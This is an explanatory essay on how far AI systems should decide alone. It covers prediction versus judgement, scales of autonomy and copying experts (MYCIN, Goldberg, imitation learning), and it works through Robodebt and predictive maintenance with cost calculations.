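# Which tasks AI should perform autonomously: prediction, classification, copying experts, and judgement calls such as sentencing

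## Prediction, judgement and degrees of autonomy

The autonomy of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the share of a task that it carries out without a person's approval. Google's Smart Reply has little autonomy. It scans an incoming email and suggests three answers, and the user picks one or writes something else. Self-driving trucks have far more, and in 2016 the mining company Rio Tinto put dozens of them to work at its remote iron-ore mines in Western Australia. The University of Toronto economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) describe both cases in *Artificial Intelligence*. They attribute the trucks' success partly to the setting, since a mine has far fewer unusual situations than a public road.

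Decades ago, engineers working with remote-controlled undersea vehicles had to decide how much to leave to the machine. Hospitals, banks and courts now face the same question. Dividing the decision into parts first helps, because a machine can be very good at one part and useless or unwelcome at the next.

### The parts of a decision

Making and carrying out a decision involves gathering the facts, predicting what they leave unknown, judging how good or bad each possible outcome would be, choosing, and acting. Agrawal and colleagues use roughly this list. Engineers divide the process in a similar way. In *What Is an Intelligent System?*, Molina (2026) describes a system that perceives its environment, assesses the situation, decides on actions and executes them. Molina adds that the system may change its environment itself or only recommend how to change it.

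The economists define prediction as using the information one has to fill in the information one lacks. This includes classification as well as forecasting. A doctor who works out from a scan whether a lump is cancer is making a prediction, because the answer is already a fact but the doctor does not know it. The economists define judgement as working out the payoffs, meaning how much each outcome is worth.

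Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, illustrate the difference between prediction and judgement with a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. The bank would approve an honest payment and refuse a fraudulent one, but it usually doesn't know which kind it has. So it needs a prediction, which is the probability of fraud, and a judgement about how bad it is to turn away an honest customer compared with paying a thief.

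In symbols, call the action x, the unknown state of the world θ, and the evidence s. The best action is the one with the highest value of

Σ P(θ | s) × u(x, θ), summed over every possible state θ.

Prediction supplies P, the probability of each state θ given the evidence, and judgement supplies u, the payoff from taking action x in that state. Textbook decision theory takes u as known, but the economists treat it as something a person has to discover, which takes time and effort.

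Suppose a model estimates from a pump's vibration that a worn bearing has a 20% chance of failing within a month. Fitting a new bearing costs $3,000, and a breakdown would cost $30,000. If the new bearing removes the risk, waiting has an expected cost of 20% of $30,000, or $6,000, so the plant should replace the bearing. It should replace any bearing whose risk is above 10%, where the two costs are equal. Someone has to use judgement once, to put a price on a breakdown, and the plant can then use that figure for every pump of that type. The plant can also check the results, because a fitter can open the old bearing to see how worn it was, and after a few years the plant can use its accounts to see whether the policy saved money.

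Suppose a model estimates that a convicted burglar awaiting sentence has a 40% chance of being arrested again within two years. This helps the judge but doesn't determine the sentence. The judge has to punish in proportion to the harm, protect the public, deter others, give the burglar some chance of going straight, and treat the case like similar ones. These aims can conflict. A long prison term protects the neighbours while it lasts, but the burglar may lose a job that would have prevented another burglary. There is no agreed rate for trading one aim against another. Whether the burglar is arrested again is evidence about the 40% estimate, but it doesn't show whether the sentence was right, because a burglar may stay out of trouble after a sentence that was much too harsh. A judgement call is a decision like this one, which depends on how to weigh competing aims, so that no later event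 shows whether it was correct.

Most real tasks require both prediction and judgement. In bail decisions, for example, American law requires the judge to decide solely on a prediction of what the defendant will do if released, according to an account that Agrawal and colleagues quote. But the judge must still weigh the risk of flight or a new crime against the harm of months in jail, which is a question of values.

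The line between prediction and judgement is less firm than it looks. Agrawal and colleagues assume that only humans can do judgement because, outside some simple experiments in closed settings, an AI had no way to work out what a person values. Their assumption is a premise of a model first presented in 2017, not a finding about what machines can do today.

Copying experts also blurs the line between prediction and judgement. A machine with sensors can record what a human operator does in thousands of situations and learn to predict what the operator would do in a new one. The economists cite an early case in which another economist, John Rust, modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. A model of Zurcher's choices includes both his guesses about which engines would fail and his sense of how much a breakdown mattered, even though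 nobody wrote either down. A machine can therefore learn judgement by predicting a person's decisions, provided there are plenty of past decisions to learn from, but it also learns the person's mistakes and prejudices.

Full automation requires the judgement to exist beforehand in some form, because somebody must decide which action follows from which prediction. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) distinguish payoff judgement, which is knowing which action to take in a given state, from opportunity judgement, which is noticing that there is something to start or improve. An engineer who replaces a pump's bearing at the right moment is using payoff judgement. Wondering why the pump wears out a bearing every spring, and finding a bent shaft, takes opportunity judgement, which a table of costs does not contain.

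### Levels of autonomy

In early work on undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised a single scale of ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) instead divided a task into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action, and rated the automation of each stage separately, from low to high. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

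Rated this way, one system can have high autonomy at some stages and low autonomy at others. A typical pump monitor is near the top for acquiring information, because its sensors run continuously, and for analysis, because its software turns the readings into a probability without human help. It might be in the middle for decisions, where it drafts a work order that a planner can cancel. It is at the bottom for action, because a fitter changes the bearing.

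Courts use something similar called a risk assessment instrument, a formula or questionnaire that estimates how likely a person is to offend again. Commonly, an officer interviews the burglar and types in the answers, so acquisition is mostly human. The formula does the analysis alone, the judge decides, and the prison service carries out the sentence. The question of whether "AI is sentencing people" in such a court therefore covers four stages, and only the analysis is heavily automated.

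AI agents are software that takes actions such as browsing the web or running code, and a newer scale rates their autonomy by what is left for the user to do. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) imagine an agent whose user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. They keep the agent's model and tools the same and vary only the user's role.

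| Level | User's role | How the research gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the work; the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent edit a plan together and split the tasks; the user can take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's preferences and expertise; the user can pause it or request changes but cannot take over |
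| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only when it is stuck, needs a password, or reaches a step that requires consent |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

Since the model and tools stay the same across the five levels, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent that must ask before each action has little autonomy, while a program that runs all day unsupervised has a lot, even if it can only call a calculator. This distinction helps correct the common assumption that better systems must be more autonomous. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting organisations' in-house agents by risk, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

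A single number leaves out some information, though. The pump monitor has no obvious place in the table, because it does the analysis without human help but cannot act on the bearing. The user-role scale suits agents that run a whole job from request to result, while the four-stage profile suits systems that do one part of a job. Either can also overstate how much control people have. An approver who clicks yes two hundred times a day has less control than the word "approver" suggests, and Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of level 4.

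### Kinds of system

Three older kinds of AI system differ in where their behaviour comes from. An expert system is a program that applies rules based on what human experts say they do, such as "if the vibration exceeds this limit and the oil is hot, order an inspection". Rule-following programs of this general type dominated AI research in the 1960s and 1970s. They played good chess and guided factory robots, but by the 1980s, as Agrawal and colleagues recount, it had become clear that they could not handle the complexity of many real settings, and most research funding disappeared.

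Supervised learning means fitting a model to past cases with known answers so that it can predict the answers for new ones. It is especially useful when people cannot state the rules themselves. For example, people recognise a familiar face at once and would struggle to explain how, but a computer can learn to match faces to names from enough labelled photographs. Similarly, a model can learn to predict bearing failures from the vibration records of several thousand bearings and a note of which ones failed.

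A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, without known answers, to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. For example, it might run a simulated pumping station for thousands of simulated years, losing points for each breakdown and fewer points for each new bearing, until it finds a maintenance schedule that loses few points. Somebody still has to decide how many points to deduct for a breakdown, so setting the reward requires judgement. In an expert system, that judgement goes into writing the rules. In a supervised model, it is made partly by whoever chooses the labels and partly by whoever sets the cut-off for action.

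Large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text, combine several of these approaches. They can answer questions, reason in words and, as agents, use tools. Their basic training resembles supervised learning, with the next word of the text as the known answer. Developers then commonly adjust them by reinforcement learning, and users can give them rules, as in an expert system, but written in plain English. Agrawal and colleagues note that such tools draw on opportunity and payoff judgement together, because writing with one involves both spotting what needs saying and telling whether the draft achieves its purpose. Asked about the burglar, a language model will produce a probability, a proposed sentence and a page of reasons, which may or may not be sound.

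*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no accepted definition of "agent". OpenAI's definition stresses doing tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic's stresses a language model's control over its own process and tools. Two products sold as agents may therefore have quite different levels of autonomy.

### Measuring a prediction

Two measures of predictive quality recur in both maintenance and criminal justice, and they are easy to confuse.

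AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random case with the outcome than to a random case without it. Suppose a model estimates the chance that each of five pumps will fail. It gives 80% and 30% to the two that later fail, and 50%, 20% and 10% to the three that keep running. There are six ways to pair a failing pump with a sound one. The pump at 80% outranks all three sound pumps and the pump at 30% outranks two, so the model orders five of the six pairs correctly and its AUC is about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

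Calibration is agreement between predicted and actual frequencies. If a model rates 100 pumps at 20%, about 20 of them should fail.

A model can rank cases well without being well calibrated, and vice versa. Halving every score in the example leaves the ranking unchanged, so the AUC is still 0.83, but if the original scores were well calibrated, the new ones are half what they should be. Conversely, if one pump in ten fails, a model that gives every pump a score of 10% is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is only 0.5 because all the pumps are tied and each tie counts as half.

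Which measure matters depends on the use. A crew with time to inspect only five pumps this week needs a good ranking. A plant that replaces bearings above a 10% risk needs good calibration as well, because if the scores were half what they should be, a bearing with a true risk of 16% would show up as 8% and would not be replaced. In the burglar's case, both measures apply only to the forecast of rearrest, so even with a model whose AUC was 1, the judge would still have to weigh the same aims when choosing the sentence.

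### The usual division of labour

A common view is that AI should handle prediction, classification and the copying of routine expert work, while people keep judgement calls, because AI lacks creativity and a sense of context. In their interview *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Euchner and Agrawal (2025) present a version of this view, in which machines excel at prediction but only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Humans Lose When We Let AI Decide* makes the point about context, contrasting data-driven calculation with human judgement that considers the social and historical setting. The argument from creativity mostly concerns opportunity judgement, the ability to see a question nobody has asked.

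People do not always keep to this division. Judgement takes effort, and in the model in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), people hand some decisions to a machine even where human input would have made the decision better. The logician and AI researcher Thomas Bolander likewise warned in 2019 that organisations might fully automate crucial decisions before anyone has reduced the technology's weaknesses, or without knowing that those weaknesses exist.

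But Bolander (2019), in *What do we lose when machines take the decisions?*, also attributes whatever is lost to the current limits of AI. If people should stay in charge of sentencing because machines are bad at context, that reason weakens as models improve at it. Other reasons do not depend on what machines can do. A defendant may be owed a decision by someone who can answer for it. And no later event shows that a sentence was correct, so there is no way to score a machine's sentences and show that it should be given the task.

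## Systems that copy experts

A machine can copy both a person's predictions and their judgement calls, so copying is an obvious choice for tasks without recorded answers. Engineers used it to build many of the early programs that did professional work. They have copied experts by writing down their rules, fitting formulas to their judgements, and recording their actions step by step. These methods fail in different ways, which affects how much autonomy a copy should have.

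### Writing down the expert's rules

MYCIN was an expert system that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. It had 200 if-then rules at first and almost 500 by 1978. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) gives rule 37 as an example. The rule applies when the laboratory has not yet identified a bacterium but knows that it is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic. It then assigns a strength of 0.8 to the conclusion that the bacterium belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

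The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that the experts chose from experience. It measures how much the facts strengthen the conclusion, rather than the conclusion's probability. If a second rule supported the same conclusion with a strength of 0.5, MYCIN would add half of the difference between 0.8 and 1, giving 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. MYCIN used further rules to choose a drug for the bacterium. One ranked clindamycin and chloramphenicol equal first against *Bacteroides*, and another ruled out clindamycin if the patient had meningitis.

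*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the program against doctors on ten difficult meningitis cases. Each case had ten prescriptions: one from MYCIN, five from infectious-disease specialists at Stanford, one each from a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student, and the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved. They rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time, compared with an average of 55.5% for the Stanford specialists and 30% for the student.

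Ten cases is a small sample, as Yu and colleagues admit, and MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was two ratings out of eighty. The test is good evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists but weak evidence that it was better. The raters also disagreed with each other. In one case, four prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four added a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Some of the 35% of ratings that found MYCIN's choices unacceptable therefore reflect disagreement among experts.

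Despite this result, doctors never used MYCIN routinely, according to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. MYCIN's builders explain in *Major Lessons from This Work* that a consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, and that doctors would rather phone a specialist. They also describe getting knowledge out of experts as the critical bottleneck in building expert systems. Experts find it hard to state their rules in the abstract, so an interviewer has to take them through real cases, draft rules, run the program and ask what went wrong.

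An expert system could still be worth its cost. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes R1, later called XCON, which checked computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, added missing parts and drew diagrams of how everything fitted together. The program grew from about 700 rules to 3,500, took more than 50 person-years of work, and remained expensive to maintain because the company kept changing its products. But it handled over 97% of orders for one family of machines, and Bobrow and colleagues heard that it earned back its development cost every few months.

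XCON worked with a known catalogue of parts, but medicine has no such boundary. MYCIN had no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatments cure them. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1996) describes telling MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines. It recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. This would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of untreated diarrhoea long before then. McCarthy also told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a man, and the program accepted this. Any doctor would notice both problems, but nobody had thought to write down such obvious knowledge. Bobrow and colleagues called common sense a "tar pit" that builders of expert systems should avoid.

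Industry still uses expert systems, and they can still have trouble with borderline cases. O'Reilly's *Sometimes Machines Make Bad Decisions* describes one that controls aluminium smelting. It alternates between overfeeding and underfeeding each smelting cell with raw material, and it usually switches at a good moment. But the right moment isn't always clear, and human experts override the system when it switches too early or too late.

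### Fitting a formula to the expert's judgements

A statistician can fit a formula to a few hundred of an expert's judgements, even if the expert can't state any rules. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, did this with 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used eleven scores from a personality questionnaire to rate 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. The patients' actual diagnoses were either psychosis or neurosis. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the eleven scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the actual diagnoses.

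The formulas then predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists did. Goldberg measured accuracy by correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The psychologists averaged 0.28 and their formulas 0.31, and 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the cases and compared them with the psychologists on the rest, the formulas were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

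A formula that copies an expert can outperform the expert because people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same scores differently on Monday and Friday. These differences have nothing to do with the patient, so they make the ratings less accurate. The formula weighs the scores as the psychologist usually does, but always gives the same rating to the same scores.

Goldberg's equations show how much this matters. Let G be the correlation between a psychologist's formula and the best possible formula of the same type. Let Rₑ be the correlation between that best formula and the true diagnosis, and let Rₛ be the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the psychologist's own formula. Then

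accuracy of the copy = G × Rₑ

accuracy of the psychologist = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + any valid insight that a weighted sum misses.

On average, G was 0.68 and Rₑ was 0.46, so the copy's accuracy was 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Multiplying this by Rₛ, which was about 0.77, gives 0.24 for the psychologists. Their extra insight adds about 0.05, for a total close to the 0.28 that Goldberg measured. So the psychologists saw something in the scores that the formulas did not capture, but it raised their accuracy by less than their inconsistency lowered it.

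Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave an accuracy of 0.35, and fitting a formula to that average did not improve accuracy further. This fits the explanation that a formula helps by removing random variation, since averaging had already removed most of it. However, having 29 people rate every patient is expensive.

Dawes (1979) asked in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* whether the experts' weights mattered much. Dawes and a colleague put the scores on a common scale, made sure each counted in the right direction, and then chose the weights at random or made them all equal. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome for three of the tasks.

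| Method | Psychosis or neurosis | First-year grades of Illinois students | Later faculty ratings of Oregon students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Formulas copied from the judges | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Random weights | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Equal weights | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Formula fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

Random weights did about as well as the weights copied from experts, or better, and equal weights beat both. In these tasks, then, the experts' contribution was knowing which facts mattered and in which direction, and a formula could add them up. Equal weights even beat the fitted formula on the two student tasks, where there were only about a hundred students to fit it to.

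Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their formulas 72%. Goldberg later rescaled some lopsided financial ratios and refitted the formulas, and 72% of the new formulas beat the officers they copied. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly, which was better than both the officers and their formulas.

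### Imitating a sequence of actions

Imitation learning trains a model on recordings of an expert's actions. Driving a truck, for example, involves thousands of decisions, each of which affects the situation the driver faces next. A skilled driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings contain almost nothing about what to do with two wheels on the verge. When the model makes a small mistake, it can end up somewhere the driver never went, where it is more likely to make another mistake and move even further from the examples. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it now meets, and here the model's own actions cause it.

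Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed how quickly a copy's mistakes can add up in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose the copy makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visits, and the task has T steps. The copy has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil at most T steps. The expected number of spoiled steps can therefore grow with the square of the task's length, up to about ε × T².

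Suppose a system that copies an expert makes a mistake once in a thousand steps and the task has 100 steps. It will average 0.1 bad steps per run if it recovers immediately from every mistake, and about 5 if it never recovers. For a task of 200 steps, the averages are 0.2 and about 19. Doubling the length therefore doubles the bad steps if the system recovers and nearly quadruples them if it doesn't. Engineers need to test such a system over whole runs, as well as measure how often it agrees with the expert on single decisions.

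Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011. They let the copy act, recorded the situations it got into, and asked the expert what to do in each. They then added the answers to the training data, retrained the model and repeated the process. In a car-racing video game, a model trained only on the expert's own laps kept falling off the track, however many laps they added. A model trained their way no longer fell off after 15 rounds.

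With this method, errors can grow in proportion to the length of the task, provided a good driver could recover from each mistake within a few steps. The method also needs a patient expert and somewhere safe for the copy to make mistakes, such as a simulator.

Large language models can have a similar problem. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models long chains of simple steps and supplied both the plan and the necessary facts. The models made more mistakes when their input contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. Developers train these reasoning models partly by reward, so the models are no longer pure imitators.

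### Copying experts or learning from outcomes

If somebody has recorded enough real outcomes, fitting a formula to them usually works better than fitting one to an expert's opinions. In Goldberg's data, a formula based on actual diagnoses added three of the questionnaire scores and subtracted two others. It reached 0.44, compared with 0.31 for the average formula fitted to a psychologist's opinions and 0.39 for the best psychologist.

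William Grove and colleagues compared the two approaches across 136 studies of human health and behaviour in their meta-analysis *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than the professionals on average. They were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the professionals were substantially better in only 6–16%. In the rest, the two were about equal, so the case for using a formula depends more on its low cost and consistency. The professionals did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

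Dawes describes a study of Hodgkin's disease that shows why it matters what a system is fitted to. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, coded the features they saw and rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the coded features did predict survival. A system that copied the overall ratings perfectly would therefore have been useless for predicting survival, even though the doctors had noticed the right features.

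Copying can remove an expert's random errors, but it preserves errors that the experts share. Goldberg quotes Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser's warning that if all the experts misjudge how much a piece of information matters, the copy will weight it wrongly too. A model trained on past court judgments could pick up the judges' shared prejudices in the same way.

Experts may also be too inconsistent for a system to learn a single standard from them. Bolander describes a Danish company, LEO Innovation Lab, that wanted to train a model to recognise psoriasis from photographs. The specialists who labelled the pictures often disagreed with each other, and some labelled the same picture differently at different times. Asking several specialists about each picture would reduce random errors, but if they follow different schools of thought, someone has to decide whose judgement to copy. MYCIN's builders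 had no tool for reaching a consensus, and the best solution they found was to put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent.

Language models imitate professionals on a much larger scale, because their training text includes textbooks, legal opinions, medical case reports and code. *GDPval* (2025), by Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, tested these models much as Yu and colleagues had tested MYCIN. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations provided tasks from their own work, and other professionals compared the models' results with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the expert in just under 48% of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting about 71% for its newer model GPT-5.2.

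These figures are strong evidence that a model can produce professional work when given clear instructions. They are weaker evidence that it can do a professional's whole job unsupervised, because each task ended with a single piece of work and left no time for small mistakes to build up. The graders agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, so here too the model had no single expert standard to match.

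### Robodebt

A simple rule can do serious damage if it has enough autonomy. From 2015 the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's income figures often covered a whole year. The scheme averaged this income over the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had reported for each one. If the average was higher and the person did not provide evidence to explain the difference, the system calculated a debt.

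Suppose a woman is unemployed for the first half of the year and correctly reports no income. She then finds a job, stops claiming benefits and earns $26,000 by the end of the year. The system divides $26,000 by 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. It then calculates that she was overpaid for six months, although she owes nothing. Averaging is accurate only for people whose income is steady, and many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work.

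Before Robodebt, a mismatch with the tax records was normally a reason for an officer to investigate, for example by asking an employer for pay records. The scheme automated the comparison and left out most of the investigation. People had to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips several years old. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this.

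In 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that the method might be unlawful, but the government went ahead. The commission described fear, shame and financial hardship among people who received the demands, and it heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving them. The software worked as its designers intended, but the rule it applied was wrong, and the government had removed the officers who might have noticed that in individual cases.

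### When a copy can act alone

XCON's errors were easier to identify and correct than Robodebt's. Its experts could agree on what a complete computer order looked like, and anyone trying to assemble the machine would notice a missing part. Digital also had a team that sorted reported errors by cause and assigned a particular person to correct each kind. Under Robodebt, the people who noticed the errors were often welfare recipients, who had little power to correct them.

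A system that copies experts can reasonably act alone on routine cases if competent experts usually agree about them and its training or rules cover the situations it will meet. Its mistakes should also be quick to notice and easy to reverse. It needs a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar cases and refer them to a person, which MYCIN lacked when McCarthy gave it a cholera case. If the task has many steps, the system must also have shown that it can recover from its own mistakes. If a decision imposes a debt or a punishment, the rule must be lawful before anyone automates it, because applying an unlawful rule consistently only harms more people.

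Copying an experienced engineer's maintenance schedule for a common type of pump could meet these conditions, since a fitter can inspect the old parts and the plant can change the schedule. Copying judges' sentences for burglary would not meet them, because sentencing is a judgement call and competent judges may disagree about how to sentence the same burglar.

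## Systems that predict and classify, in maintenance and medical screening

Systems that copy experts depend on what the experts know. Supervised learning can instead use recorded outcomes, such as which machines broke down and which patients turned out to be ill. One common use is predictive maintenance, which uses sensor readings to predict when a machine will fail so that it can be repaired shortly before. Older approaches replace parts on a fixed timetable, which wastes parts that still work, or wait for a breakdown.

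### From sensor readings to a work order

Suppose a plant has hourly vibration and temperature readings from several hundred pumps, and a record of when each bearing failed. An engineer divides the readings into one-day windows and summarises each with a few numbers, such as the average temperature and how fast the vibration is rising. The engineer then uses the failure record to label each window. The label can be yes or no, for whether the bearing failed within the next 30 days, or the number of days until failure, which engineers call the remaining useful life.

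Training adjusts the model until its answers for these past windows are as close as possible to the labels. The engineer then tests it on pumps left out of the training data entirely, because two windows from the same pump look alike, and a model can score well on a familiar pump without having learned anything about pumps in general.

The finished model produces a new risk estimate every hour, and someone has to turn these estimates into alarms and work orders. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, does this for the graphics processors (GPUs) that run its AI services with a system called Falcon, described in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Falcon raises an alarm only if several of the latest estimates exceed a threshold, then holds back repeat alarms about the same fault for a set time. In a test on one kind of memory fault, removing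 the requirement for several high estimates raised the share of failures caught from 42% to 69%, but lowered the share of alarms that were correct from 61% to 29%.

Many researchers develop their methods on C-MAPSS, a dataset of simulated jet engine failures that NASA published in 2008. Each engine starts out healthy, develops a fault and gets worse until it fails, with readings from 21 sensors for every flight. The model trains on complete histories, then estimates how many flights remain for test engines whose records stop some time before failure.

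An engine with 300 flights left can look the same as one with 200, so researchers often treat any remaining life above 125 flights as 125. Many also apply this limit when they score predictions on test engines, which makes the results look better. In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026) had an AI agent rebuild four published methods. With the limit, three of them came close to their published accuracy, with typical errors of about 14 to 19 flights. When the agent rebuilt the methods to predict the true remaining life, all four had errors of 31 to 37 flights on the same engines. The errors were still 25 to 34 flights for engines within 125 flights of failure, where accuracy may matter more to a planner than it does for a healthy engine with 200 or 300 flights left.

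The difference was larger for a set of real bearings from Paderborn in Germany. Three published methods had reported accuracies above 99.6% at telling healthy bearings from those with different kinds of damage. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on bearings not used in training, as they understood the original papers to have done, and accuracy was between 58% and 67%. They could not confirm that the tests matched because they could not get the original division of the data. But a plant always applies its model to new bearings, so the lower figures are a safer guide to how well the methods would work there.

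### Rare failures and missing outcomes

Well-maintained machines seldom fail, so a model's accuracy is misleading. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026), a survey of 68 studies, points out that if faults make up less than 1% of the data, a model that labels everything "normal" is over 99% accurate but never finds a fault. Recall and precision are more useful measures. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of real failures that the system catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

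Precision depends heavily on the base rate, or how common failures are. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) reports a test on 100 C-MAPSS engines, of which 25 needed maintenance. The model caught 24 of them and raised false alarms on 3 of the other 75, so 24 of its 27 alarms were correct. If an airline had 1,000 engines and only 20 needed maintenance, a model with the same error rates would raise about 19 correct alarms and 39 false ones, so only about a third of its alarms would be correct.

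Preventive repair causes a different problem, because it removes the outcome used to train the model. If a plant replaces every bearing after 8,000 hours, nobody finds out whether a particular bearing would have lasted another week or another two years. Statisticians call such a record censored, and they have methods that use the fact that the bearing lasted at least 8,000 hours.

The problem is worse if fitters replace bearings because they look bad. If they always act when the vibration gets strong, strong vibration is hardly ever followed by a breakdown, and a model trained carelessly on these records could learn that strong vibration is safe. A successful prediction system creates the same problem for the system that replaces it, since each failure it prevents is missing from the next set of training data. The plant can recover some of this information by opening the bearings it removes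 and recording how worn they are, or by running a few to failure on a test stand. C-MAPSS avoids the problem only because its engines are simulated and can be run until they fail, which no airline would do with real engines in flight.

There is also less real data than the number of sensor readings suggests, because a million readings may come from only five bearings. Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AssetOpsBench*, reviewed 135 public industrial datasets and found only one with work orders or other information about how people had operated the equipment. Many good results therefore come from laboratories. For example, *Track Component Failure Detection Using Data Analytics* (2025) reports an average precision of 99.4% for detecting faults in railway track circuits, but it used laboratory data, so the result doesn't show how well the method would perform on a working railway.

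### When acting on an alarm pays

As with the pump's worn bearing, replacing a part pays when waiting has a higher expected cost. If p is the probability that the part will fail, C the cost of replacing it and F the cost of a failure, this means

p × F > C, or equivalently p > C / F.

If a replacement costs $20,000 and a failure costs $200,000, the threshold is 10%.

Suppose a plant has 1,000 such machines and 20 of them (2%) will fail this year. Its alarm catches 18 of those 20 (90%) and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980 (5%). An inspection costs $1,000 and shows whether the part is about to fail.

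| Policy | Inspections | Replacements | Failures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 20 | $4,000,000 |
| Replace the part after every alarm | 0 | 67 | 2 | $1,740,000 |
| Inspect every machine and ignore the alarm | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | $1,400,000 |
| Inspect after every alarm, and replace if necessary | 67 | 18 | 2 | $827,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms (27%) are correct. But that is well above the 10% threshold, so replacing the part after every alarm still costs less than half as much as doing nothing. Inspecting first halves the cost again, because it avoids 49 unnecessary replacements.

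The same reasoning gives thresholds for inspection. If an inspection costs I, then inspecting first costs I + p × C on average, since the plant pays for a replacement only if the part needs one. This is cheaper than waiting when p is above I / (F − C), which is about 0.6% here, and cheaper than replacing the part immediately when p is below 1 − I / C, or 95%. A machine with an alarm has a 27% risk, so the plant should inspect it. An alarm that is usually wrong can therefore be useful when inspection is cheap. Of the 933 machines without an alarm, 2 will fail, a risk of about 0.2%, so the plant should neither inspect nor replace their parts.

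The best policy can change when failures are rarer. Suppose the plant has 10,000 machines and still only 20 failures. The alarm again catches 18 of them, but it now flags 499 healthy machines, so fewer than 4% of alarms are correct. Replacing the part at every alarm would cost $10.74 million, compared with $4 million for doing nothing and $1.28 million for inspecting each flagged machine first.

These calculations assume that a new part always prevents the failure and that inspections are perfect. If a new part prevented only 80% of failures, the threshold for replacing one would rise from 10% to 12.5%. If inspections missed a fifth of the failing parts, inspecting first would cost $1.48 million in the original example. If they missed more than about 28%, replacing the part after every alarm would be cheaper. The cost of a failure is also an estimate, and where people could be hurt, it includes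 a judgement about how much to spend to prevent an injury.

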